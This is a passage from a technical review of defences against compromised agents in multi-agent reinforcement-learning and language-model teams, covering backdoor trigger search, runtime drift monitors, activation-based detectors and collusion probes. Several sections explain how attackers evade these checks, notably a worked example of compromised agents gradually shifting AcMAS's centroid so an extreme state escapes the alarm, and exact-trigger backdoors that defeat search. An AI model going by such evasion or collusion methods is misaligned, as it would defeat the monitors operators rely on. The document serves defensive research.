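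Accuracy was consistently higher with HATRPO than with MADDPG. Shefin and colleagues attribute this to HATRPO's smoother gradients, since HATRPO limits how far a policy can change in each training update, whereas MADDPG adds exploration noise. They attribute the low correction rate in the five-agent game to influence that is weak and spread over many teammates. Neither explanation was tested separately.

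The paper also doesn't compare its method with other ways of finding the source, on the grounds that Lischke's and Kazari's detectors address different problems. But an action-prediction detector flags particular agents, so an investigator could run one for every agent and name the first agent flagged as the source. A hijacked agent may be easier to catch this way, because its actions are wrong from the first step of the attack.

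Stage one already requires each agent's policy and observations, so a monitor could compare every action with the one the policy would choose, without a prediction network. For the one kind of attack tested in these experiments, this check would probably identify the source sooner, and it wouldn't need the critics.

The check would fail if the attacker falsified the observations instead, because the agent's actions would then match what its policy recommends for the false input. Stage one might be more useful against this attack, since the original test was designed for falsified observations. Shefin and colleagues tested only the worst-action attack, not falsified observations, the case that would best justify their method.

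### Striking at sensitive and insensitive moments

A separate experiment tested whether G and D identify moments when one agent can easily disturb another. For each ordered pair of agents, Shefin and colleagues intervened in the same episode at a "critical" moment, when G was high and D was positive, and at a "robust" moment, when G was low and D was zero or negative. They replaced agent j's action with an equally strong attack at both moments and measured what followed over windows of equal length. The experiment took 6,000 runs with three agents, 20,000 with five, and 1,200 in SMAC.

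The table shows how often the critical intervention had the larger effect. If the type of moment made no difference, the figures should be near 50%:

| Setting | Algorithm | Duration of instability | Loss of reward | Loss of estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3% | 51.2% | 49.9% |
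| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4% | 56.6% | 72.1% |
| SMAC | MADDPG | 54.5% | 47.7% | 53.2% |
| SMAC | HATRPO | 59.7% | 52.7% | 45.7% |

In Simple Spread, the derivatives clearly predicted how long a teammate would stay unstable. The evidence from SMAC is much weaker. With 600 pairs, 54.5% is about two standard errors above chance, and the pairs come from only 100 episodes, so they aren't independent.

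Shefin and colleagues conclude that instability reveals vulnerabilities that reward and value don't show, but much of this instability may do the team little harm. They define instability by the remainder from stage one, so a policy can count as unstable while the agent still does its job. In three of the six settings, attacking at the critical moment reduced reward more in at most 51.2% of pairs.

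The pairing controls for differences between episodes and between agents, but not between moments. For example, agents may be easier to disturb when they are close together near a landmark, whichever teammate misbehaves. Attacking an agent outside the pair at the same moments would show whether the effect is specific to that pair. The design also changes G and D together, so it can't show whether the second derivative adds anything to the first. Even a perfect result would only show when agent 3 can disturb agent 1, whereas traceback requires determining whether agent 3 or another teammate did.

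### Sensitivity and causation

Stage two uses a critic's derivatives to estimate how agents affect each other, but critics aren't normally trained to get their derivatives right. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, point out that critics are usually trained to predict reward accurately and learn the derivatives only implicitly. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) describes it as an open problem whether leading methods learn accurate derivatives.

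A critic can estimate the value accurately and still get its derivatives badly wrong. Suppose a teammate's action a has no effect on the true value, but the critic adds an error of 0.01 × sin(100a). The critic's value is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its first derivative swings between −1 and 1 and its second between −100 and 100, so the monitor would register strong influence where there is none. The monitor can also miss real influence if the critic uses ReLU units, a common type of network unit that makes the output piecewise linear. The critic's second derivative is then zero almost everywhere, and so is D unless another part of the calculation adds curvature.

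Even exact derivatives would describe only the effects of small changes to an action in the current state. The worst-action attack can replace an action with a very different one, and its effects reach agent 1 as the agents move and respond over several steps.

A contagion graph seems best used to suggest hypotheses that an experiment can then test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) recommends the same use for saliency maps in single-agent work. These maps mark the parts of an image to which an agent's network is most sensitive. In the game Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks, the highlighting didn't follow the gap.

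If the failure was recorded in a simulator, an investigator could replay the episode with the same random events, but let agent 3's own policy choose its actions from step 5 to step 8. If agent 1 then stays stable, agent 3's bad actions caused the alarm. Testing each agent this way in a team of five would take five replays.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to measure how much of an action's effect passes through particular teammates. To find how much of the damage passed through agent 1, the investigator would keep agent 3's bad actions and the others' real actions, but make agent 1 act as it would have if agent 3 had behaved normally. The change in the outcome is the effect transmitted by agent 1. In the paper's experiments, other agents' responses often accounted for a large part of an action's effect. Without a simulator, the method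 needs an extra assumption about how chance enters each agent's decisions and the environment, because recordings alone generally can't determine the transmitted effect.

Directly measuring an agent's influence on a teammate's behaviour takes less computation. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the KL divergence between the teammate's action probabilities given agent k's actual action and those probabilities averaged over the actions k might have taken. This avoids the critic's derivatives, but it measures influence on a single action and doesn't follow the effect through to the outcome.

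### Several sources and larger teams

Shefin and colleagues assume that each episode has a single source. If an attacker controls two agents, the traceback still follows one chain to one agent, and the operator may put the other back into service. Keeping several arrows into each node doesn't solve this, because an arrow may come from another compromised agent or from a healthy one that passed the disturbance on. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead divides responsibility among all earlier actions, which allows for several causes but leaves the operator to decide how large a share justifies removing an agent.

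The computation also grows with the team. A full graph needs derivatives for every ordered pair of agents at every step in the window, which means 20 pairs for five agents and 870 for thirty. Computing D requires only the product of H with one vector, so the monitor never has to build the whole matrix, but Shefin and colleagues still list computation among the method's limitations. In larger teams, a lower correction rate may be a bigger problem than computing time. For MADDPG in Simple Spread, the rate fell from 66.9% to 40.1% when the team grew from three agents to five.

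## Finding a backdoor in a trained policy

The detectors described so far check whether an agent has stopped behaving as it did in the recordings. A backdoor, however, is already in the policy when the recordings begin. Suppose a team gets the policy for its left-hand hunter from an outside supplier, and someone has trained that policy to stand still whenever the prey moves in a particular pattern. If the prey never makes that pattern in 20,000 episodes of ordinary play, the hunter does its job throughout. A teammate's prediction network then learns the backdoored policy's normal behavior and gives the hunter a healthy score.

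Comparing each action with the one the policy would choose doesn't reveal the backdoor either, even after the trigger appears, because the hunter's own policy makes it stand still. Kazari, Shereen and Dán want a detector to return 0 whenever an agent's own policy produced its actions, so a detector that was perfect by their definition would always return 0 for this hunter.

Action prediction has a better chance of detecting a backdoor once the trigger appears, because standing still in the middle of a chase is improbable given the recordings. It can't show beforehand that the policy contains a backdoor. If the trigger occurred in the recordings, the network may have learned to predict the harmful behaviour.

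### What can release a backdoor

The simplest trigger is a fixed pattern in what the agent observes, such as a small patch in the corner of a screen. In a multi-agent setting, the trigger can also be another agent's actions. The attacker then only needs to control something the victim can see, such as the prey or an opposing player, and doesn't need access to the victim's sensors. Some triggers are spread over several steps so that no single observation looks odd. The harmful behaviour may start only after the trigger has ended.

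### Searching for an unknown trigger

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of six moves by the prey, which has five possible moves at each step. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 such sequences. A tester who needs one second per sequence could try them all in an afternoon, but longer triggers quickly make this impossible:

| Steps in the trigger | Possible sequences | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 4.3 hours |
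| 10 | 9.8 million | 113 days |
| 15 | 30.5 billion | 967 years |
| 25 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 9 billion years |

The tester also doesn't know how long the trigger is, and the trigger may work only from certain positions. If the moves are continuous, no finite list covers them all.

A guided search uses the hunter's reward to choose which moves to try next. If each correct move lowered the reward slightly, the tester could find the moves one at a time, in at most 5 × 6 = 30 tests. But if the reward falls only when all six moves are right, it can't guide the search, because the other 15,624 sequences look the same.

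Many learned backdoors probably lie between these extremes, because neural networks tend to respond to inputs that resemble their training inputs. If any sequence with at least four of the six moves right triggered the backdoor, 265 sequences would work, and a tester who picked sequences at random would need about 59 tries on average.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trigger. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) selects starting positions where the agents' value estimates disagree. Selecting positions this way can't reveal a trigger that appears later in the episode.

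### Training an opponent to set it off

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) describe *PolicyCleanse* as the first defence against backdoors in competitive games. The backdoors they studied make one player fail, typically by falling over, after its opponent performs a series of movements. The tester can run the suspect agent in a simulator, control its opponent and read the suspect's rewards, but cannot access the policy's parameters.

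The method trains an opponent to make the suspect fail:

1. The opponent moves freely for a fixed number of steps, 40 in a race between four-legged "ants" and 10 in games between humanoids. At each step, it receives the suspect's reward with the sign reversed.
2. The opponent then stays still for 50 steps while the suspect plays on. The tester adds up the suspect's rewards over this period and reverses the sign.
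3. If the suspect did badly enough, the opponent receives a bonus of 1,000. Otherwise it receives a penalty of 1,000.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the opponent's policy, and the process repeats.

The pause in step 2 gives the suspect agent time to fail, since its rewards drop clearly only after about 40 steps. The pause also helps distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary loss. An opponent trained on reversed rewards might beat the agent by learning to play well, but a healthy agent should cope with an opponent that has stopped moving.

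For humanoids, "badly enough" means that the suspect falls over. For ants, Guo and colleagues first run the suspect 500 times against a motionless opponent and record the reversed total each time. The threshold is

median + 4 × 1.4826 × (median distance from the median).

The factor 1.4826 converts the median distance into a standard deviation if the totals follow a bell curve. If the suspect usually earns 100 points and the median distance is 10, the threshold is −100 + 59.3 = −40.7, so the search succeeds if the suspect earns less than about 41 points.

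The tester runs many searches, each with a different random seed that fixes the starting conditions, and concludes that the agent has a backdoor if any search succeeds.

### A perfect score and its weak points

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and classified all of them correctly. Single searches were much less reliable. Within 2,000 rounds of training, as few as 11.6% of seeds led to a trigger for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At those rates, if searches were independent, a tester would need 38 searches for ants and 11 for humanoids to have a 99% chance of finding the backdoor.

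In another of the paper's experiments, three seeds were enough to find every backdoor, and a single seed found about 80% in three of the games. The lower rates are probably due to backdoors that make the agent stand still or act at random. These cause fewer failures, and the paper describes them as harder to find.

A run of 2,500 rounds took about six hours on one graphics card, although the method generally found a trigger within the first 1,000 rounds. If six hours covers only one seed, 38 full searches run one after another would take more than nine days.

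Another problem with the comparison is that in three of the four games, the backdoored agents had networks with memory and the clean agents had simpler networks without it. The search may have exploited a weakness of the memory networks that has nothing to do with backdoors. In the fourth game, Sumo, both kinds of agent had memory, but the backdoored ones often failed when they saw almost any unfamiliar movement, so they were easy to detect. Testing clean agents with memory in all four games would have removed the doubt.

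An absence of false alarms among 50 clean agents is also compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 6%.

Guo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who made the backdoored agent fail more slowly so that its rewards stayed above the alarm level. This attacker evaded the search in all four games, but its attacks became at least 19.6% less effective, and in three games the agent failed barely more often than a clean one.

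### Repairing the policy

A successful search gives the tester recordings of the suspect agent failing. Guo and colleagues replace the suspect's actions in those recordings with ones that earn as much reward as possible, found by further optimisation or by using the actions a clean agent would take. They then retrain the suspect to imitate a mixture of corrected and ordinary recordings. The repair takes about two hours.

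The repaired agents also won more often against opponents using the attacker's real trigger, so the repair wasn't limited to the triggers that the search found, which often look different from the real one. Their win rates were at least 3% higher than those of agents repaired with an earlier method based on ordinary fine-tuning. A defender with another supplier could also reject the policy instead of repairing it.

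### Cooperative teams

Guided search is harder to apply to a cooperative team if the reward doesn't fall when the trigger appears. BIRD, a defence from 2023, reconstructs a possible trigger and checks for an unusual drop in reward. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested it on nine backdoored StarCraft models, and it recognised only two. They attribute the failures to a delay between the trigger and the harm.

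Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the team while it runs instead. At each step, their detector compares the probability p that a policy gives each action with that action's mean μ and standard deviation σ in clean runs:

drift = ½ Σ ((p − μ)/σ)².

If an action's probability has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a rise to 0.60 adds 4.5 to the drift. The detector combines the average drift with the share of steps whose drift values are rare. For teams, it can also track how abruptly the drift changes.

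The mean and standard deviation are calculated across all situations together, whereas an action-prediction detector predicts what the agent should do in its current situation. A backdoored policy may therefore show little drift in these statistics if its action probabilities are ordinary overall but wrong for the situation.

When the drift has been high for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing actions. In a cooperative team, it replaces each agent's action with probability one half, using the most common clean action for that point in the episode. Because it does this for every agent, it doesn't have to identify the backdoored one.

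Yu and colleagues tested it on teams trained with QMIX and with COMA, another cooperative algorithm, using a fixed visual pattern as the trigger. The table gives win rates with the trigger present. SHINE (2024), like BIRD, reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy:

| Defence | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary retraining | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| BIRD | 95.1% | 93.6% |
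| SHINE | 98.6% | 88.1% |
| BehaviorGuard | 96.9% | 94.2% |

Without a trigger or a defence, the teams won 99.1% and 95.1% of games. BehaviorGuard did about as well as the best of the other methods here. It had a clearer advantage against triggers made of action sequences, recovering about 95% of the lost performance in cooperative games, compared with 84% for SHINE and 82% for BIRD.

These figures measure recovery, which is weak evidence of detection, since ordinary retraining restored most of the wins without detecting anything. The replacement actions also worked surprisingly well, given that they were chosen only by time step and ignored what was happening in the game. They may work less well where episodes vary more.

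Yu and colleagues report detection directly in the competitive games, with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.98. They also claim that backdoored policies show unusual drift even without a trigger, which would let a defender find a dormant backdoor. But the AUCs measure how well clean episodes are distinguished from triggered ones, so they don't test this claim.

The claim also depends on where the clean baseline comes from. If the baseline comes from the suspect policy's own trigger-free runs, later trigger-free runs will match it and won't reveal the backdoor. If it comes from a clean policy for the same task, the defender could deploy that policy instead.

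### When only the exact trigger works

A policy supplied as a sealed program might contain a separate harmful policy that an if-statement switches on when the exact trigger appears. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested PolicyCleanse on backdoors of this kind in the same four competitive games, and its average AUC was 0.503, no better than guessing. They attribute this to the backdoor bypassing the learned parameters, but PolicyCleanse never uses those parameters. It needs only a reward that guides it towards the trigger. A better explanation seems to be that an almost-correct trigger has no effect on this kind of backdoor, so the reward can't guide the search.

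PolicyCleanse had an average AUC of 0.718 against learned backdoors in Guo and Huang's tests, which scored individual steps. Its earlier perfect score was for classifying whole agents, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Their own detector monitors the agent during use. It fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 clean episodes and measures the model's uncertainty about each new step. In a simplified version with one recorded point, the uncertainty at a distance r from that point is 1 − e^(−r²), which is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Behaviour unlike anything in the clean episodes therefore produces high uncertainty, whatever the trigger was.

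In the competitive games, the detector's average AUC was 0.859 against learned backdoors and 0.878 against the if-statement backdoor. Guo and Huang describe the recordings as the suspect agent's own clean runs, so the result suggests that a baseline learned from a backdoored agent can still expose the backdoor once it is active. But they also say they excluded the tested policies from the model's training, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the suspect's own recordings.

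They scored only the first four steps after the trigger, because the backdoored agents typically needed at least seven to ten harmful steps to lose a game. An early alarm would leave time to intervene. In a further test on two Atari games, the detector caught 75% to 80% of harmful steps but also flagged about 10% of clean ones, which would mean about 20 false alarms in a clean episode of 200 steps.

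### What a clean result proves

Inspection and monitoring require different things from the defender:

| | PolicyCleanse | BehaviorGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before deployment | During use | During use |
| Access | Simulator, opponent's actions, suspect's rewards | Action probabilities | Observations and actions |
| Preparation | About 6 hours for 2,500 rounds | 19 minutes for a baseline in single-agent games | 20,000 clean episodes |
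| Meaning of no alarm | The search found no trigger | No persistent drift so far | No unfamiliar behaviour so far |

BehaviorGuard also made the policy about 18% slower to run in the single-agent games.

Suppose one policy in ten from a supplier has a backdoor, and a search finds 80% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If one search finds nothing, the chance that the policy has a backdoor falls from 10% to 2.2%. After three independent searches that find nothing, it is below 0.1%.

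Now suppose that half of the backdoors respond only to their exact trigger, so the search can't find them. Three clean searches then reduce the chance of a backdoor only to 5.3%, and further searches barely lower it because they would miss the same backdoors.

The absence of an alarm from a monitor is even weaker evidence that the policy has no backdoor, because the trigger may not have appeared yet. But a monitor can respond to a backdoor that inspection missed, if the alarm comes before the harmful behaviour has decided the game.

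## Compromised agents in teams of language models

Language models can also work as a team, passing text to one another. One might look up facts, another write an answer and a third check it. Operators rarely train such teams together by reinforcement learning. They usually take ready-made models, give each one a role in a written instruction, and decide which models send messages to which.

A teammate's next action is much harder to predict when the teammate is a language model. A hunter in Simple Tag has five actions, and its teammates can learn how probable each one is. A language model's action is a piece of text. If each word of a 50-word message could be chosen from ten reasonable options, there would be 10⁵⁰ ways to write it, so even an honest message would be extremely improbable. Honest models also make mistakes, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) assumes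 that a teammate can't distinguish these from deliberate manipulation.

As in a learned team, a trusted member can turn hostile and its influence can spread. In *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), teams of DeepSeek-V3 models discussed commonsense questions while some members tried to mislead the rest. In one set of randomly connected teams, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 24% in the opening round to 76% three rounds later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of growth breaks the classical methods for tolerating Byzantine agents, which assume a fixed, known number of them.

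### Distance from normal activations

While a language model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, compare an agent's activations with those of a healthy team. They expect an attack to disturb the activations even when the resulting text looks harmless. Their detector, AcMAS, works as follows:

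1. The operator records a healthy team at work. For each response, AcMAS takes the final layer's activations at the last word (or word fragment) and scales them to a vector of length 1.
2. The average of these vectors is the centroid, μ.
3. When the team is in use, AcMAS computes each agent's distance δ = 1 − h·μ, where h is the agent's current activation vector, also scaled to length 1.
4. If δ is above 0.12, AcMAS flags the agent.

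If the healthy vectors all point in nearly the same direction, a distance of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

Setting the threshold requires examples of attacks, although computing the centroid does not. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on labelled data from healthy and compromised agents. The best threshold was between 0.10 and 0.14 in each of their five test settings, so one value suited them all fairly well. At 0.08 the false positive rate rose to 12%, and at 0.16 the detector missed 15% of compromised agents.

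If the team works in rounds, AcMAS also updates the centroid:

new centroid = 0.7 × old centroid + 0.3 × average of the agents it didn't flag in the last round.

Updating the centroid lets it follow the team as a discussion develops. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.87 without the update. In asynchronous teams, where each agent acts whenever its next task is ready, the centroid stays fixed.

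### How an undetected agent moves the centroid

The update treats every unflagged agent as healthy, so a compromised agent that escapes detection helps to define what is normal.

Suppose activations consist of only two numbers and a team has five agents. Three healthy agents always produce (1, 0), and the centroid starts there. An attacker controls the other two and keeps them at (0.92, 0.39), which is under the threshold. The average of all five agents is then (0.968, 0.157), and the centroid moves towards it. The last column of the table gives the distance of a more extreme state, (0.85, 0.53), that the attacker wants to reach:

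| Round | Centroid | Distance of the compromised agents | Distance of (0.85, 0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 2 | (0.990, 0.047) | 0.070 | 0.133 |
| 3 | (0.984, 0.080) | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 4 | (0.979, 0.103) | 0.059 | 0.114 |

Moving to the extreme state would trigger the alarm in the first three rounds but not in round 4. With a fixed centroid, the distance would stay at 0.150, and AcMAS would flag the move in any round.

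The three healthy agents limit the drift here because they keep pulling the centroid back. A compromised majority that moved gradually could drag the centroid so far that the healthy agents crossed the threshold, and the update would then leave them out of the average. Xu and colleagues report an F1 above 0.90 with up to half of the agents compromised and a decline beyond that. Their result is consistent with this risk, but their attackers didn't try to steer the centroid.

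They acknowledge that such gradual attacks remain an open problem, and suggest using only agents classified as normal in the update. Their formula and the example already do this, so the suggestion doesn't help. The operator could also keep the original centroid and flag any agent too far from either centroid. That would catch the move in round 4, but it would probably bring back some of the false alarms that updating prevents.

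AcMAS also uses the centroid to repair flagged agents. It pulls a flagged agent's activations towards the centroid, more strongly the further away they are, and has the agent write its response again. A contaminated centroid would therefore weaken both detection and repair.

### Detectors that use the communication graph

Xu and colleagues compare AcMAS with two detectors from 2025 that need only the team's text. Both detectors represent the team as a graph, with a node for each agent and an edge from each sender to each receiver.

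G-Safeguard uses a text-embedding model to turn each agent's responses, and the messages along each link between agents, into vectors. A graph neural network then combines each agent's vector with those of the agents that send it messages, and outputs the probability that the agent is compromised. The network is trained on labelled examples of attacked teams. After each round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of every flagged agent.

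In the DeepSeek teams described above, this defence kept the share of wrong or malicious agents at 32% after three rounds, compared with 76% without it. A detector that Wang and colleagues trained on teams of eight also reduced the share from 51% to 12% in a team of 65. But when the agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku models and the attack came through their tools, the share was higher with the defence than without it in all four graph shapes, for example 29% compared with 21% in a chain.

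*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not need labelled attacks. It describes each agent with a vector built from the agent's own response, the average of its neighbours' responses and the average of the whole team's. It trains only on healthy teams and creates artificial anomalies by adding noise to some agents' vectors. The network learns to give healthy agents similar representations and noisy agents different ones. It then treats an agent as suspicious if its average similarity to the others is low.

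Their results show that G-Safeguard depends heavily on its training data. Against false memories planted in agents answering commonsense questions, its AUC was 0.94 to 0.96 in the main comparison, but 0.60 to 0.64 when its training examples came from a different type of attack. BlindGuard's AUC was 0.73 to 0.79.

BlindGuard's score relies on most agents being honest. If five of eight agents repeat the same falsehood, they resemble most of the team and the three honest agents stand out. Miao and colleagues always compromised three agents and had the detector flag the three most suspicious, so it was given the number of compromised agents in advance, as the traffic-signal ranking was. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also always flags three agents.

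Cutting off the original attackers may also come too late. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines an infected agent as one that the attacker doesn't control but that switches from a right answer to a wrong one during the discussion. When the defence dealt only with the attackers, infected agents kept spreading the error, and after three rounds attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when it dealt with both groups.

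INFA-Guard separately estimates the probability that an agent is compromised and the probability that it is infected, using the fact that an infected agent must have a compromised or infected neighbour. It replaces compromised agents but only rewrites the replies of infected ones. With GPT-4o-mini agents, tool attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. Tracing a failure to its source requires the same distinction between compromised and infected agents, but INFA-Guard learns it from labelled examples instead of working backwards from an alarm.

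### AcMAS against the graph detectors

Xu and colleagues ran their main comparison on teams of gpt-oss-20b, an open model. They tested misleading text written to look like ordinary input, altered tool outputs, and false entries in an agent's memory, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. PREM and TAM are general methods for finding unusual nodes in a graph. The ranges cover all five test settings:

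| Detector | F1, in rounds | F1, asynchronous | AUC, in rounds | AUC, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.987–0.995 | 0.976–0.988 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.906–0.943 | 0.614–0.706 |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 | 0.781–0.822 | 0.503–0.552 |
| PREM | 0.33–0.64 | 0.24–0.43 | 0.483–0.846 | 0.342–0.583 |
| TAM | 0.26–0.51 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.411–0.502 | 0.169–0.358 |

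AcMAS had a false positive rate of 4% to 7%. Its detection accuracy stayed above 97% on four open models and in teams of 8 to 80 agents. AcMAS added only about 0.2% to the models' running time.

For teams that work in rounds, the gap between AcMAS and G-Safeguard is much smaller in AUC than in F1. G-Safeguard ranked the agents well but was poor at deciding which ones to flag, and its F1 varied widely between runs. Part of AcMAS's advantage may therefore come from a better-chosen threshold.

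The asynchronous results favour AcMAS more clearly, since the graph detectors assume rounds and AcMAS doesn't. The paper's abstract gives F1 scores of 0.93 for AcMAS and 0.38 for the graph detectors. The 0.38 matches the average across G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, whereas G-Safeguard alone averaged 0.43.

TAM's asynchronous scores are oddly low, with an AUC below 0.19 in four of the five settings. Reversing its ranking in those settings would have given more than 0.81, better than either of the purpose-built graph detectors. *SAIGuard* (2026), which also uses TAM as a baseline, describes it as looking for agents whose messages fit poorly with their neighbours'. Perhaps the compromised agents had already persuaded their neighbours, and so resembled them more than healthy agents resembled theirs. As with the traffic signals, an operator couldn't have known in advance to reverse the ranking,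 but the text evidently contained useful evidence.

Repairing agents also worked better than isolating them. Teams produced a final answer 98% of the time with AcMAS and 83% with G-Safeguard. The difference was largest on HotPotQA (96% and 68%), where each of five agents handles one step. With repair, accuracy on commonsense questions returned to 98.6%, close to the 98.9% of an unattacked team. This recovery is surprising because at full strength the repair replaces an agent's activations with an average that contains almost nothing about the current question.

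### Seeing a hostile instruction and obeying it

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested whether detectors can recognise when an agent has read a hostile instruction but ignored it. In simulated committees of three to eight agents, some members received a secret instruction to push the group towards a particular decision. Others received the same instruction plus a sentence saying that they had decided to refuse, and these agents did refuse.

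Their re-implementation of AcMAS flagged 88% of the agents that obeyed and 85% of those that refused, so the distance from the centroid seems to measure mainly whether hostile text is present. The exact figures may not carry over to Xu's attacks because the task was different. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test agents that had resisted an attack. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a similar gap between exposure and compliance in single agents. An agent's activations can reveal that it was exposed to an injected instruction, but the attack succeeds only if the agent acts on it.

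An alarm for exposure is still useful, since it shows where the hostile text entered the team. But exposure is a poor reason to isolate an agent, because the agents that resisted the text may be the ones best able to stop the error from spreading.

A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations, can do somewhat better. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to every agent and combines the scores, since the monitor doesn't know which agents are colluding and even ten agents could form 1,013 groups of two or more. The best combination for each of four models had an AUC of at least 0.99 on a card game unlike the training task, but the probes transferred only partly to agents that colluded without being instructed to.

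Mohsin and Rahman found that a probe of this type could not distinguish agents that obeyed the instruction from agents that refused (AUC 0.46). Training it with refusers as negative examples raised the AUC to 1.00, but it fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' context. They then gave agents identical prompts and let them choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices reached an AUC of 0.73 when the instruction was removed, so activations contain some evidence of the decision itself.

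They also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, without any hostile instructions, and their probes identified those agents with an AUC of 0.995. This is encouraging for finding hidden behaviour in a supplied model, but these agents were pursuing their goal during the test, unlike a model with a dormant backdoor.

### New tasks, closed models and jointly trained teams

A centroid from one task can be useless on another. Xu and colleagues built one from 100 healthy recordings of commonsense questions, then gradually added healthy recordings from a new task. The false positive rates were these:

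| Recordings added | Tool-use task | Memory task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

At first the detector flagged every healthy agent. Xu and colleagues suggest discarding the old centroid and computing a new one from 50 to 100 recordings of the new task. This takes little effort, but the operator has to notice the task has changed and be sure the team is healthy while recording it.

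AcMAS also requires access to each model's activations, so it cannot monitor closed models that an operator can reach only through a provider's service. A team that mixes several open models needs a separate centroid for each. Graph detectors can monitor closed models because they use only text. They might also detect a message that an attacker alters after the sender writes it, which leaves the sender's activations normal.

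None of these experiments used a team trained jointly by reinforcement learning. A learned policy has activations too, so an operator with access to the networks could try the same method. It would probably work better against falsified observations than against hijacked actions. A hijacked hunter's network still works properly, so its activations would stay normal until the hunter ended up somewhere unusual. A single centroid would also have to cover every stage of the chase.

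The graph detectors would need a bigger change. They rely on an embedding model that already represents the meaning of ordinary sentences, and no such model exists for the message vectors that agents learn to send each other during training.

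## Detecting an attack or training to withstand it

A team can learn a policy that performs tolerably well with a compromised member, so it doesn't have to rely on detecting the attack or identifying that member.

### Acting on a belief about each teammate

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, treat a compromise as a hidden draw at the start of each episode. Every agent has a type, which is 0 if it is cooperative and 1 if an attacker controls its actions. At most one agent has type 1, and types stay fixed until the episode ends. (The same group designed the attack that lured an honest robot away from its teammates.)

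Agents don't know each other's types, but they can update their beliefs as they play. In training, half the episodes have no attacker, and in the rest each agent is equally likely to be the compromised one. With three hunters, a given teammate is therefore compromised in one episode out of six. Suppose this teammate makes a move that an attacker would make three times as often as a healthy hunter. Bayes' rule triples the odds, from 1:5 to 3:5, so the belief that the teammate is compromised rises from 17% to 38%. A second such move raises it to 64%, and a third to 84%.

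The policy maximises

E over p(θ|H) of [ min over attacks of V_θ ],

where H is the agent's history, θ the list of types, and V_θ the team's expected return for those types. The attacker does as much harm as it can, and the agent averages over who the attacker might be, given what it has observed. According to Li and colleagues, earlier robustness training in effect averages over the probabilities before play begins, which can produce a compromise that suits no particular case.

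Calculating the belief exactly would require the teammates' policies, which a deployed agent doesn't have, so a recurrent network estimates it from the agent's own history. The network trains in simulation, with the true types as labels, and the policy takes the network's output as an extra input. This detector has no threshold, so a belief of 40% can change the agent's behaviour a little without triggering an alarm.

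Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the best belief-based policy does at least as well against the worst attacker as the best policy based on the starting probabilities. The proof depends on the belief converging to the truth, but an episode of the hunt lasts only 25 steps, and no belief can converge if the compromised agent behaves just like a healthy one.

The best policy may have to act at random when a teammate is compromised. In one simple test, two agents play 100 rounds and must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. If an attacker controls one agent, the other agent can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds half the time. Robustness training could therefore make detection harder, because an agent that acts at random is hard to predict.

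The other two tests were a foraging task with four agents and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. After training a team, the researchers froze its policies and trained a new attacker against each member in turn. In all three tests, the team's reward came close to the best achievable under attack and matched the reward of a version that knew the true types. The researchers also tested random teammates, falsified observations and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all the attacks, the belief-based team beat the baselines by 5.8% in the simple game, 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft.

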